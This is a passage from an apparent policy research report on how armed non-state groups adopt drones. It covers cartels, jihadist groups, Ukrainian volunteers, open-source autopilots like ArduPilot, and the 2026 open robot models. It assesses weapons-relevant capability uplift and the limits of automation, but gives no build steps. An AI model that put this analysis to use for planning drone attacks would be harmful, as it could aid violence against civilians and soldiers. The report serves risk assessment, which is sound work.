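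The March 2025 thesis also predicted that groups without territory, a strong supply chain or a sponsor would find it easier to save up drones for one large attack than to sustain a campaign. The Gao attack looks a lot like one that a group saved up for.

ISSP's first drone operation was more ambitious than ISWAP's first. ACLED noticed that fighters in an Islamic State video of the assault spoke Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region where ISWAP operates, and suggested that more experienced ISWAP drone operators may have helped. This would fit Horowitz's account, since ISSP would have skipped the early stages by borrowing people who had been through them. The evidence is slender, though. ISWAP itself had only 16 recorded drone incidents at that point, six of them scouting flights.

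Somalia shows that connections to a capable drone force don't guarantee quick progress. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that authorities in the Puntland region intercepted five armed drones in 2024 that the Houthis had sent to militants there. ADF Magazine describes both the local jihadist group al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch as working with the Houthis on drones. Al-Shabaab also holds territory, but it still uses its drones mainly for reconnaissance, despite its link to the most capable non-state drone force in the world.

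### Criminal groups in Latin America

Mexican cartels first used modified quadcopters for smuggling in the early 2010s and turned to attacks later, according to GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026). In JCAT's *Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems by Designated Mexico-based Cartels a Potential Danger* (2025), US counterterrorism officials assess that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) has a trained group of drone operators and probably began arming drones in about 2021.

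The cartels have plenty of money, easy access to shops, and rivals who are also arming. This has led to frequent attacks with fairly low death tolls. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises a count by a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found 221 armed drone incidents from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people in total. The CJNG accounted for 42 incidents, but researchers could not attribute 136 to any particular group.

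Annual totals can reveal little about a group's ability. La Nueva Familia Michoacana, a smaller cartel, had 6 drone incidents in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 2 in 2025, but 15 of the 20 in 2024 fell within three days in March. The group may have had a stock of drones and used it in one offensive, rather than gaining and then losing ability.

In Colombia, drones spread to almost every major armed group within about two years. The Guardian reports that the country's defence ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, while ACLED counted 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The ministry's zero for 2023 is doubtful, because *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), from the UN's mine-clearance agency, UNMAS, describes a sustained increase since 2019. Better counting probably explains some of the later jump. But ACLED also found attacks in 41 municipalities in 2025,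 up from 12 a year earlier, so much of the growth must be real. Drones plausibly spread so fast because these groups fight each other as well as the state, and a group without drones would be at a disadvantage against rivals that had them.

Cartels may also have sent people to Ukraine to learn to fly drones. According to KEDT (2026), Defense News reported in July 2025 that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating Latin American volunteers in the country's International Legion who allegedly had cartel ties and had joined to get FPV training. The inquiry began after Mexico's intelligence service warned that some Mexicans had enlisted for this purpose. The report does not establish that anyone completed the training and brought the skill home. If the allegations are true, organisations able to buy almost any commercial drone still thought it worthwhile to send people into a war to learn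 how to fly one.

### Lone attackers and small cells

Most drone plots by individuals and small cells have failed to materialise, according to Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*. In October 2025, Belgian police broke up an alleged plot to attack the prime minister with a drone. Mohamed Al Bared, an engineering doctoral student in Britain, built a prototype that he meant to send to the Islamic State. In Tennessee, Skylar Philippi was arrested as he prepared to fly an armed drone into a power station, and he pleaded guilty in 2025. In March 2026, Kuwaiti authorities arrested an alleged Hezbollah cell with at least six small drones.

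These people had drones, and several had relevant education, including one of the Belgian suspects, who was studying cybersecurity. Channels that support the Islamic State have circulated drone manuals since April 2024, so a lack of written instructions was not the obstacle either. Dass concludes from such material that the barriers are falling quickly, but the outcomes suggest that the remaining barriers are still high.

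Someone in a Brussels flat cannot practise the way a pilot could outside Mosul, because test flights attract attention. Attempts to obtain explosives do too. An insurgent group that loses ten drones can study what went wrong and try again the next week, whereas a lone attacker may get one attempt and has no experienced colleague to ask. Small cells also encounter the police much earlier in the process than groups that control territory.

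The sample is biased towards failure, because many cases come to light only when police intervene, and nobody can know how the interrupted attacks would have gone. But a successful attack would be hard to miss, and as of March 2025 terrorists had not carried out one with drones in a Western country. Drones have been more practical for scouting. For example, a Michigan National Guard member accused of planning a mass shooting at a military base for the Islamic State allegedly scouted the base with a consumer drone.

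### The scarce inputs

Access to small drones explains very little of the difference between these groups. NCITE, the Nebraska research centre that counted the Mexican attacks, noted in a seminar summary that unconnected groups use the same models and tactics (NCITE, 2026). Money explains only a little more. Large programmes cost more than a few quadcopters (one front company handled over $500,000 of drone-related transactions for the Islamic State in the first half of 2016), but the cartels are rich and their drone attacks remain fairly basic.

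State sponsorship best explains the highest level of capability, particularly long range and a supply of drones that continues despite heavy losses. Below that level, the groups that advanced had experienced people and somewhere to train. HTS and the Islamic State had both for years, and Hamas had them in Gaza, while the lone attackers had neither. Rivals and stronger enemies seem to explain which groups start using drones, as in Colombia, better than which groups improve.

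These factors do not reliably predict which groups will advance. JNIM and al-Shabaab both hold territory and have contacts with capable groups, yet JNIM has stopped advancing and al-Shabaab has hardly begun to attack with drones. The causes are also difficult to separate, because the same few groups tend to have land, money, recruits and foreign allies, and the perhaps ten well-documented programmes are too few for statistical analysis to distinguish their effects.

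The counts are also unreliable. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites an ACLED figure of at least 69 drone strikes by JNIM since 2023, while The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) links the group to more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years. For Mexico, Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) reports that a later study by Haugstvedt found 44 documented incidents between 2017 and 2024, far fewer than the Nebraska team's 221 for a shorter period. Stricter rules about what counts as a documented attack probably account for much of the gap, so trends within one dataset are more reliable than comparisons between datasets.

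Evidence about skill is weaker still, because much of it comes from videos that the groups released themselves. The FLA chose to publish the footage that shows its precision, and no group has a reason to post its crashes. Governments may also want to play down damage at a base or blame a foreign enemy for training the attackers. But the claim that practised pilots are scarce also fits the small number of strikes at Kidal, the reported trips to Ukraine and the poor record of people working from manuals. If that claim is right, automated guidance that reduced the need for pilots would help many of these groups more than another cheap drone would.

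## What did hobbyists and maker communities contribute?

Most of the armed groups that tried drones were short of experienced pilots. Hobbyists who wanted model aircraft to fly themselves had been working on the same problem since 2007. They did the work in public and gave most of it away. By 2011, years before the Islamic State first dropped a bomb from a quadcopter, free software could fly a hobbyist's drone through a whole planned flight without a pilot. Yet there is surprisingly little evidence that armed groups used this software directly.

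### How amateurs made small drones easy to fly

Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the magazine *Wired*, started the website DIY Drones in May 2007 while building an unmanned plane around a Lego robotics kit. Members published their code and circuit-board designs so that others could copy them. *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects* (Mellis, 2008) described one of their projects, ArduPilot, as a $110 system for piloting a hobby plane.

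The first ArduPilot board, which Anderson designed with Jordi Muñoz, steered a model plane to its destination but did not keep it level. Owners of all but the most stable planes also needed a separate stabiliser for about $70, according to Make's *ArduPilot*. ArduPilot was still the cheapest autopilot available, and the first batch sold out in seven minutes.

According to ArduPilot's official timeline, the first board appeared in May 2009 and the code repository in November 2009, although Anderson counts from 2007. That winter, volunteers rewrote the program so that it could stabilise the plane, circle over a point and return the plane to where it had taken off. In August 2010 one of them released Mission Planner, a companion program for planning flights. In April 2011 Jason Short, another founder, flew the first fully autonomous mission with the project's multi-rotor version, and from then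 on users could plan a flight in advance instead of flying it by hand.

Betaflight is software for people who want to fly drones themselves, especially racers. A quadcopter stays in the air only if its motors change speed many times a second, which no human could manage by hand, so the software converts the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds. According to its website, Betaflight descends from MultiWii, a program that used motion sensors from Nintendo game controllers. Volunteers adapted MultiWii to faster chips and called the new version Baseflight. After a disagreement, they split off a version called Cleanflight, and Betaflight later split from Cleanflight as a place to experiment.

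Early flight-control programs needed a lot of adjustment before a drone would fly well. A hobbyist writing in FPV Frenzy's *Betaflight vs Cleanflight* remembers long sessions with early Cleanflight, connecting the drone to a computer or phone after every take-off to change the settings one by one. Many people have since worked on the software. Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* lists 6,455 contributors to Betaflight, probably including people who only reported a bug.

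| Software | What it took over from the user | What the user still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First ArduPilot board | Steering a plane from point to point | Add a stabiliser, build and launch the plane, set up the board |
| ArduPilot by 2011 | Keeping the aircraft stable, holding a position, flying a route, returning home | Assemble and configure the aircraft, plan the flight, work out what went wrong |
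| Betaflight | Balancing the motors and, over time, much of the adjustment | Assemble the drone and fly it at speed through a camera |

Betaflight therefore still requires the user to pilot manually, the skill that armed groups have found hardest to acquire. ArduPilot automates most of the flying, but it requires technical work that a beginner can easily get wrong.

### What a community passes on

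The most visible thing these communities spread is working code. It costs nothing to copy, and every copy is as good as the original.

They also spread standard designs and formats that let parts from different makers work together. In August 2010 a small company shipped drone frames that the ArduPilot project adopted as its first standard. By November 2012 someone had cloned an ArduPilot board. Pixhawk, a common flight-control board, followed in 2013, and the MAVLink messaging format let drones communicate with other equipment. These standards meant users no longer depended on one supplier. When 3D Robotics, the company founded by Anderson and Muñoz, stopped paying for ArduPilot's development in 2016, volunteers continued it through a non-profit organisation.

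Manuals, wiring diagrams and old forum threads matter because they let a stranger repeat what the original builder did. Righetti and Boulanin point out that without proper testing and documentation, even technical experts may struggle to reuse someone else's code or data.

Hobbyists help each other with problems the manual doesn't cover. For example, a beginner describes a crash on a forum, and someone who has had the same crash suggests a cause.

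Beginners need that kind of help because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the sort of skill that al-Qaeda's operatives went to Hezbollah to learn. People who have this knowledge often can't explain it fully. Beginners can read in a manual that a soldered joint should be clean and firm, but most people learn to recognise a bad one by making several. An experienced builder can look at a wobbling drone and know which setting to change, while a newcomer with the same manual tries each one in turn.

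Software can sometimes make tacit knowledge unnecessary. Hobbyists who spent hours adjusting Cleanflight learned by feel how the settings affected the drone. Once better software did most of the tuning, newcomers could get similar results with much less practice. Code can spread the benefit of a skill much faster than people can learn the skill, but only for the parts of a job that programmers have automated.

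### What reached armed groups

The supply of parts is the best-documented route from the hobby world to armed groups, because parts leave physical evidence. The Islamic State bought model aeroplanes and components from hobby firms that apparently did not know who the customer was.

The evidence for open-source code is weaker. Righetti and Boulanin write that groups such as the Islamic State have misused both commercial drones and open-source software, and name one program, "QGround". They support this single sentence with citations but don't say which unit used the program or how often. If open code mattered to the Islamic State at all, it was probably in its home-built planes.

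In the ArduPilot forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user reported seeing images of military drones, especially from the Middle East, with products from the ArduPilot ecosystem. A developer replied that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. This is worth taking seriously because the developers follow their software closely, but neither poster distinguished armies from armed groups.

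Written instructions also reached armed groups and their supporters, including the Islamic State's jet-engine plans and the drone manuals in its supporters' channels. These instructions seem to have been of little use on their own.

No available source documents members of a drone hobby forum personally coaching an armed group, knowingly or not, though some may have helped a fighter without realising it. The known personal help came from others, such as state sponsors, foreign recruits and, reportedly, people with experience of the war in Ukraine.

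Two further links are plausible but rest on inference. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian drone makers widely use Betaflight. Some armed groups now fly similar drones, so many of theirs probably run Betaflight or closely related software. Hobbyists may also have influenced DJI or helped create demand for its products, in which case their largest contribution to armed groups was indirect. By 2011, less than two years before DJI unveiled the Phantom, hobbyists had shown that a cheap drone could hold its position and fly home by itself. But DJI's engineers could also have developed the same features independently.

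Free access to code has not led quickly to its use. According to ArduPilot's timeline, two enthusiasts flew 50 planes together in August 2015. More than ten years later, the Tuareg rebels who attacked the camp at Gao airport apparently still had people flying most of their drones. They may have preferred human pilots because people cope better with the unexpected, but it seems at least as likely that they had nobody who could set up and test software to fly the drones.

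### ArduPilot's pledge and Operation Spiderweb

ArduPilot's developers adopted a code of conduct in January 2018 (ArduPilot, 2018). They state their aim as autonomous vehicles "for the peaceful benefit of all" and pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of systems that use the software. They also promise to try to understand the purpose of any work they join if there is reason to think the vehicle may become a weapon. Unacceptable behaviour includes changing the software to support weapons and knowingly designing, testing or using armed systems that run it. These prohibitions apply to developers even when they are not representing the project. The maintainers can reject contributions and ban contributors.

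The code binds people who choose to join the development team. Someone who only downloads the software hasn't promised anything.

The developers know how limited this rule is. In the forum discussion about military use, one of them said the team had voted on it some years earlier and could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise armed versions. The developer admitted that the line is hard to draw because the project fully supports search-and-rescue equipment, which can be similar to military equipment. Another participant described being "a bit selective" about whom to help and how. Somebody suggested there might be a way to prevent weapons use altogether, but nobody in the thread offered one.

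The project also refuses to discuss military matters, according to a reply posted on its behalf in the thread *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?* A user had asked about electronic warfare in Ukraine, and the reply said the project takes no part in any war or conflict. Such refusals withhold personal help but leave the code, manuals and standard parts available. The refusals could still matter to a small group with no engineer of its own, though they make little difference to a government.

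On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked air bases deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Rudra, in *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*, reports that the operation used more than 100 FPV drones, which agents had smuggled across the border in modified containers on lorries. According to Ukrainian reports, the attack destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, cites lower American estimates of about 20 aircraft hit, 10 of them destroyed. Even the lower figure is a serious loss, because many of the targets were long-range bombers.

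ArduPilot handled navigation for the drones in Operation Spider's Web, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Rudra writes that videos of the operation made the software's role clear, and that operators used it to set flight paths. ArduPilot was made for hobby planes, and the operation was one of the most damaging drone attacks of the war.

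ArduPilot's founders sounded more astonished than troubled. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that Anderson wrote on LinkedIn, beneath footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Short wrote on X that he would never have predicted it and had "just wanted to make flying robots". Neither man condemned the use in those posts, although the current developers had pledged not to support such uses. The pledge did not hinder the SBU, which didn't need the developers' help.

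Spiderweb is weak evidence about what an armed group could do with ArduPilot, because the SBU is a state intelligence agency. The operation reportedly took 18 months to plan, and the agency could draw on a wartime drone industry, thousands of experienced pilots, and people who could organise a smuggling operation across Russia. ArduPilot was the only major ingredient that anyone could have had for free. The operation is therefore a warning only about non-state groups that already have nearly everything else.

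### How fast Ukrainian volunteers scaled up

Ukraine's volunteer workshops give a better idea of what ordinary people can learn from a community. When soldiers told friends and relatives they needed more drones, civilians with no background in the field started assembling them at home. The Washington Post's *As Ukraine runs low on ammo, civilians build troops DIY drones* (2024) describes a florist who built drones at the desk where she used to arrange bouquets. *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025) reports on a biophysicist soldering in a Kyiv basement.

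One group, Social Drone, began with three friends who made five to ten drones a week. Little more than a year later, it had 1,200 volunteers and made about 700 a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine’s homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military’s needs*. That was 28 times as many drones each week as the Tuareg rebels launched at Gao, but still equivalent to less than 2% of Ukraine's estimated output in 2024.

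Small groups could also produce drones in large numbers. A video producer in Odesa started Tricky Drones with money from selling an inherited flat, and within a year it was making about 1,000 drones a month with two rooms, about a dozen volunteers and one paid employee. That is roughly a third of Social Drone's output with about a hundredth of the people, presumably because Social Drone's members mostly built one or two drones at a time in the evenings.

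The volunteers received all four kinds of support at once. They assembled standard parts, mostly from China, and could use free software. Ukrinform's *Fedorov calls on Ukrainians to assemble FPV drones at home* reports that Ukraine's digital minister promoted a free course, People's Drone, in January 2024. The course combined lectures with live online meetings. The Kyiv Independent interviewed an IT worker who had no experience before he found Social Drone. Every finished drone at Social Drone gets a test flight, and other workshops get videos from soldiers of their drones in use, so builders learn of their mistakes.

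Motivated beginners can learn assembly within months. Flying in combat takes longer to learn, and the workshops leave that to the army. The Kyiv Independent found Ukrainian experts divided over whether the money spent on home assembly would do more good if it went to companies.

An illegal group could not easily copy these conditions. Ukrainian volunteers had a government advertising for recruits, donors who paid for parts, couriers who delivered them, and a legal place to test the result. Public support can also cross borders. *From Brussels with love* (Schultz, 2025) describes a workshop in Belgium that had sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine. The workshop kept its location secret but could still raise donations and invite a journalist in. A terrorist cell in the same city would lack the donors, the volunteers and the feedback. Groups that govern territory, as Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham did in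 Idlib, have conditions much closer to those in Ukraine.

### Printed firearms and communities that want to arm people

Unlike ArduPilot's developers, who never wanted to supply fighters, some designers of 3D-printed guns did want to arm the public. *Behind the Mask* (2023), from the research centre ICSR at King's College London, describes a movement of enthusiasts, hobbyists and ideologues who regard bearing arms as a human right. The movement's best-known designer became a symbol of the cause of universal access to firearms and built an influential online network around it.

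These communities work much as the drone forums do. According to *Printing Terror*, a 2024 academic study, designers, publishers, makers and users test each other's work, report faults and release improved versions, so they provide personal help as well as files. *Printing Terror* counted 35 incidents in 18 countries in which far-right extremists made, acquired or planned to make printed guns. The count includes plots that police stopped and some people who had only collected the files with clear intent, so it measures interest more than violence.

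Even a community that wants to arm people may refuse to help extremists. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025) describes Jim Holmgren, an alleged neo-Nazi whom Swedish authorities suspected of planning an attack in 2021. Holmgren took information from printed-gun forums while hiding his politics, because the administrators removed open extremists. The drone record contains no comparable case of an alleged attacker drawing on a hobby community under false pretences. Holmgren's case also suggests that a forum's refusal to help extremists can achieve little when members judge each other only by what they post.

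The comparison with printed guns has limits, because a gun is useful to an attacker as soon as it works and needs no pilot, radio link or maintenance crew. Printed guns also appeal most where ordinary ones are hard to buy, whereas consumer drones are legal and cheap in most countries. A drone forum is therefore more useful to someone trying to modify a drone than to someone who only wants a basic one.

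### Today's open-robotics community

The nearest equivalent of DIY Drones for robot models is the community around LeRobot, a free software library from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder.

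The LeRobot library spreads code effectively. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can train a model in fewer than 100 lines of code and run one in fewer than 40. The library includes π0 and SmolVLA, along with smaller models for single tasks. *LeRobot v0.6.0* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes the July release, which adds a vision-language-action model that can work on a cheap arm without further training. People without a graphics card can rent one through the same command, and those who don't want to type commands can use a browser for everything from setting up the arm to running a trained model.

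Its parts standards are nearly as strong. The SO-100 and SO-101 arms, which hobbyists can partly print at home, cost about €225, and a small mobile robot with an arm costs about €230. ALOHA, a two-armed research system, costs around €21,000. The library supports motors from two major low-cost makers, so the same program can control several machines. Owners of other robots have also adopted its common format for recordings. Hardware for beginners keeps appearing, including a $399 walking robot that Hugging Face aimed at AI developers (Fried, 2026, *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*).

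Written instruction is improving too. The July release included a guide to newcomers' most common questions, such as which graphics card they need and how long training will take. Personal help is harder to measure. Academics, companies and hobbyists all contribute code to the library, and one contributor added a model he had helped create, but these contributions don't show how much help beginners get with troubleshooting their robots.

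Open Robotics, an organisation behind the widely used robot software ROS, pledged in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* not to arm mobile robots or support others who do. Righetti and Boulanin note that a military version of ROS already exists.

Recordings are the main thing LeRobot spreads that the drone forums did not. When someone steers a robot arm through a task, the recording captures how they moved, including adjustments they could not have put into words. A model trained on it can repeat some of what they did. Someone who downloads the recording can therefore get a little of that person's tacit knowledge without meeting them. By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) counts 26,991 robotics datasets on Hugging Face in 2025, up from 1,145 a year earlier, which made robotics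 the largest category on the site.

People are sharing less skill than these totals suggest. The datasets from the two cheap arms average about 15 recorded attempts each, compared with nearly 1,600 for the Panda, a more expensive arm common in research. Cadene and colleagues put the minimum for training a popular small model at about 50 attempts, and the user has to train that model again whenever conditions change. Most of the cheap arms also sit on a desk, where their owners teach them tasks such as picking up a cube. Their recordings don't show how to choose a robot for rough ground, keep it running or work out why it failed, so people still have to learn that from experience or find someone to ask.

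## What can released robot models do for an armed group that it cannot already do?

As of December 2026, released robot models can do very little for an armed group that it cannot already do. The best open robot model on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 test completes fewer than half of the tasks, all of which involve moving objects around a simulated table. The automation that has changed the drone war in Ukraine comes from much smaller programs that each do one job, such as keeping a drone pointed at a vehicle. Better models could one day make up for some of what armed groups lack, especially experienced pilots, but for now most groups can have people do the same work for less.

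### The releases of 2026

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on 5 August. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a package that covers every step from adapting the model to a robot to running it, and includes code for repeating the company's tests. People recorded most of the training data, more than 100,000 hours, without a robot, by doing everyday tasks with a handheld gripper and a camera. A second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots.

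Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, followed on 10 September with UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, a model for humanoid robots. According to 凤凰网's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026), a single model handled 64 tasks on real robots, some at a table and others that required moving the whole body around. The task count doesn't show how often the robots succeeded.

Runway released Praxis-1, a world action model with 27 billion parameters, on 11 November. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that the licence and the fine-tuning recipes matter more than the model's test score, because companies with unusual machines can adapt the model without handing their data to a vendor. An armed group would also value being able to keep its data private.

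NVIDIA had introduced another world action model, GR00T 2, two days earlier. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that the company had already published 100,000 hours of first-person video of people at work and planned to release the weights and code in December. On 1 December NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models.

GR00T 2 is probably the most important of the four for armed groups, because it needs so little data from the user's own robot. On 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, NVIDIA found that it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five. Recording the five demonstrations took less than three minutes, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. For π0, Physical Intelligence had needed between 1 and 20 hours of recordings. GR00T 2 can also learn a skill from demonstrations recorded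 on different hardware. A robot arm assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after training on demonstrations that people gave with a handheld gripper. But the model still needs some general recordings of the robot's own movements, so a group with a home-built machine would have to make those first.

More evidence now also supports Runway's finding that ordinary video can substitute for robot recordings. When NVIDIA used more human video in training, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

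Any group that can buy dozens of drones can also buy the hardware needed to run these models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Praxis-1's weights take up about 54 gigabytes, more than three times what OpenVLA needs, so the gaming card that Runway lists as supported presumably runs a compressed version. NVIDIA has a lighter model, GR00T 2 Turbo, that runs on the computer inside Unitree's G1 humanoid and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction.

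### What the test scores mean

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduces 120 simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks things up and puts them somewhere else. A typical instruction is "Pick up the red pepper and place it in the mug". The models tested had learned only from recordings of a real arm, so none could score well by memorising the simulator. Each model gets ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 episodes in total.

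Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts. Runway lists 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action, 36.8% for NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano and 28.0% for π0.5, the successor to π0. With 1,200 attempts, chance alone can move a score by almost three points either way, so Praxis-1 may not be better than FLUX 3 Action, but its lead over π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues examined π0.5's failures more closely. It completed about 30% of the simple tasks but only 13.5% of the complex ones. When they made the instructions vaguer, its overall success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. On two easy tasks it coped well with unusual lighting and new backgrounds, but its success rate dropped to 60% when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. Anyone who builds their own robot may therefore get worse results just from mounting a camera slightly differently from those in the training data.

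The simulated scores seem to reflect real ability. RoboLab ranked models in the same order as RoboArena, a test on physical robots, although only four models had been tested on both, and the two orders would match by chance one time in 24. But RoboLab covers only rigid objects on a table, with no cloth, cables or bags, in indoor scenes where nobody is trying to stop the robot.

The success rate of Xiaomi's model depends heavily on the test. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the company's paper on the model, reports that the largest version succeeded 79% of the time at four household jobs, such as putting away shoes, in rooms that were new to it, though it had trained on those jobs. In simulated kitchens, the model completed 80.2% of single-step tasks but only 32.1% of longer tasks that combined those steps in new ways. It did worst on RoboDojo, a broader test that also covers precision, memory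 and long sequences through 42 simulated and 18 real-world tasks, according to *RoboDojo* (2026). It succeeded in 13.9% of simulated attempts there, which was still the best result in the paper's comparison. The figure for open-ended instructions was 3.6%.

PAISI puts typical published success rates in controlled tests at 80% to 90%. The lower figures are a better guide for an armed group, because its tasks would rarely match anything in the training data and its surroundings would keep changing.

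### How closed models compare

Some of the highest scores now belong to closed, general-purpose models, which their developers designed mainly for work such as reasoning and programming.

| Model | Open weights? | RoboLab-120 | RoboDojo, simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | 74.8% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | No | – | 64.9% |
| Praxis-1 | Yes | 46.2% | – |
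| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Yes | – | 13.9% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 28.0% | 6.9% |

The RoboDojo figures for the two closed models may include partial credit. If they do, the fair comparison is with the Xiaomi model's score of 20.1, though the gap is large either way.

The closed models are much slower, though. In the NVIDIA study that produced the 74.8%, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. A simulation can pause for that long, but a robot in the real world may have to react sooner, for example to a falling object. Docca describes another approach that NVIDIA is promoting, in which general AI agents write the code that controls a robot. That code can run at full speed because the agent doesn't have to choose each movement.

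NVIDIA has also combined the two kinds of model. A general reasoning model plans the job and checks the results, while GR00T 2 handles the movements. An armed group could do the same with an open reasoning model, and no provider would see how it was used. Progress in open language models therefore also makes open robot models more useful.

### How errors add up over a longer job

A useful job usually consists of several tasks in a row. Suppose there are three, each as hard as the average RoboLab task. Praxis-1 would complete all three with a probability of

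0.462 × 0.462 × 0.462 ≈ 0.099

or about 9.9%. More reliable robots have the same problem when the job is longer. Ten steps at 90% each all succeed only about 35% of the time, and to finish ten steps nine times out of ten, a robot has to get each one right about 99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, but real steps are usually connected. If they all depend on the same thing, such as a well-placed camera, the robot will tend to succeed at all of them or fail at all of them. In the extreme case, where it can do either all three tasks or none, it finishes the job 46.2% of the time. But a clumsy first step can make the next one harder by leaving an object somewhere awkward, which could push the success rate for the whole job below 9.9%.

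Retries help a lot if the failures are random. Allowing a second attempt at each task raises the success rate per task from 46.2% to 71%, and the chance of finishing all three to about 36%. For the ten steps with a 90% success rate each, a second attempt at each step raises the chance of finishing all ten from 35% to about 90%. But a model that always succeeds at nearly half the tasks and always fails at the rest could also average 46.2%, and retries would not help it.

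Retrying also requires someone, or some other program, to notice the failure before it causes damage. In NVIDIA's test, in which robots assembled three kinds of toy, GR00T 2 alone succeeded in 71 to 84 attempts out of 100, depending on the toy. With a reasoning model supervising it, that rose to 97 or 98. If the attempts were independent, the supervised robot would complete ten assemblies in a row at least 74% of the time, and the unsupervised one at most 17%. A person watching through the camera could have a similar effect by taking over when something goes wrong, but the group would then again have to supply an operator and a radio link.

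Attackers may tolerate more failure than customers do. PAISI expects households to reject robots that fail a fifth of the time, whereas armed groups have kept launching drones even though only about half of the recorded attacks reached their target. An insurgent group in open country loses some money when it loses a robot, but a robot that stops halfway could end a lone attacker's plot, because police can trace the machine to its buyer.

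### Three technologies that share the name "AI drone"

Vision software that follows an object is the simplest of the three, and armies already use it. This small program finds something in the camera image and keeps the drone pointed at it. Consumer camera drones have a version for filming cyclists. The software can't process instructions or do anything else.

In Ukraine this software often takes over for the last part of a flight, when the radio signal is most likely to fail. According to reports from late 2024, thousands of drones were completing attacks without direct human control. The developers of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone say it can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and Russia has advertised similar features in its Lancet drone. Another Ukrainian system finds about 12,000 enemy vehicles a week in video, but it helps people choose targets and doesn't fly drones.

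Many drones that fly by themselves don't interpret images at all. Russia's Shahed-type drones, for example, head for coordinates that someone entered before launch.

Reports of swarms need similar care, because strictly speaking the drones in a swarm coordinate their movements among themselves. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, found no true swarms in Ukraine up to early 2025. She described stacks, in which soldiers fly several drones at different heights and pass information between the crews. One Ukrainian company had software that let a single operator direct up to seven drones. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have probably gone further since then.

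Language-guided models for flying robots are a separate technology and still mostly a research subject. A user might type "fly to the far end of the field and look behind the barn", and a model such as NavFoM would produce waypoints for an ordinary autopilot. Evidence from Ukraine up to early 2025 includes no confirmed case of such a model being used in combat.

The time these models take to choose an action is an obstacle to using them on fast drones. OpenVLA makes six predictions a second, and an FPV drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres between them. The same drone would travel more than 800 metres in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to choose one action. A computer that can run a large model is also a heavy load for a small drone. Both problems are less serious for a bigger quadcopter that can hover while it waits for the next instruction, so scouting seems a more likely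 early use than attack.

The 2026 releases belong to the third technology, general manipulation and humanoid models. Ukraine and Russia both use ground robots, but soldiers drive most of them by remote control. No evidence up to early 2025 suggests that either army had used a general manipulation model to control one in combat.

No non-state group with a documented programme is confirmed to have used any of the three in an attack. The Islamic State came closest when it tried to commission a tracking camera in 2015 and apparently failed. Even the Tuareg rebels' mass launch at Gao reportedly relied on human pilots. The Houthis' long-range drones probably follow coordinates set before launch, as the Iranian models they resemble do.

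Object-following software will probably be the first of the three to appear in an armed group's attacks, and a group may already have used it without anyone noticing. On video, a drone that follows a vehicle by itself for a few seconds looks like one flown by a good pilot, and investigators would have to recover the electronics to tell the difference. Keeping models like Praxis-1 closed would not prevent this, because object-following software is much smaller and comes from other sources.

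### Replacing a pilot's skill

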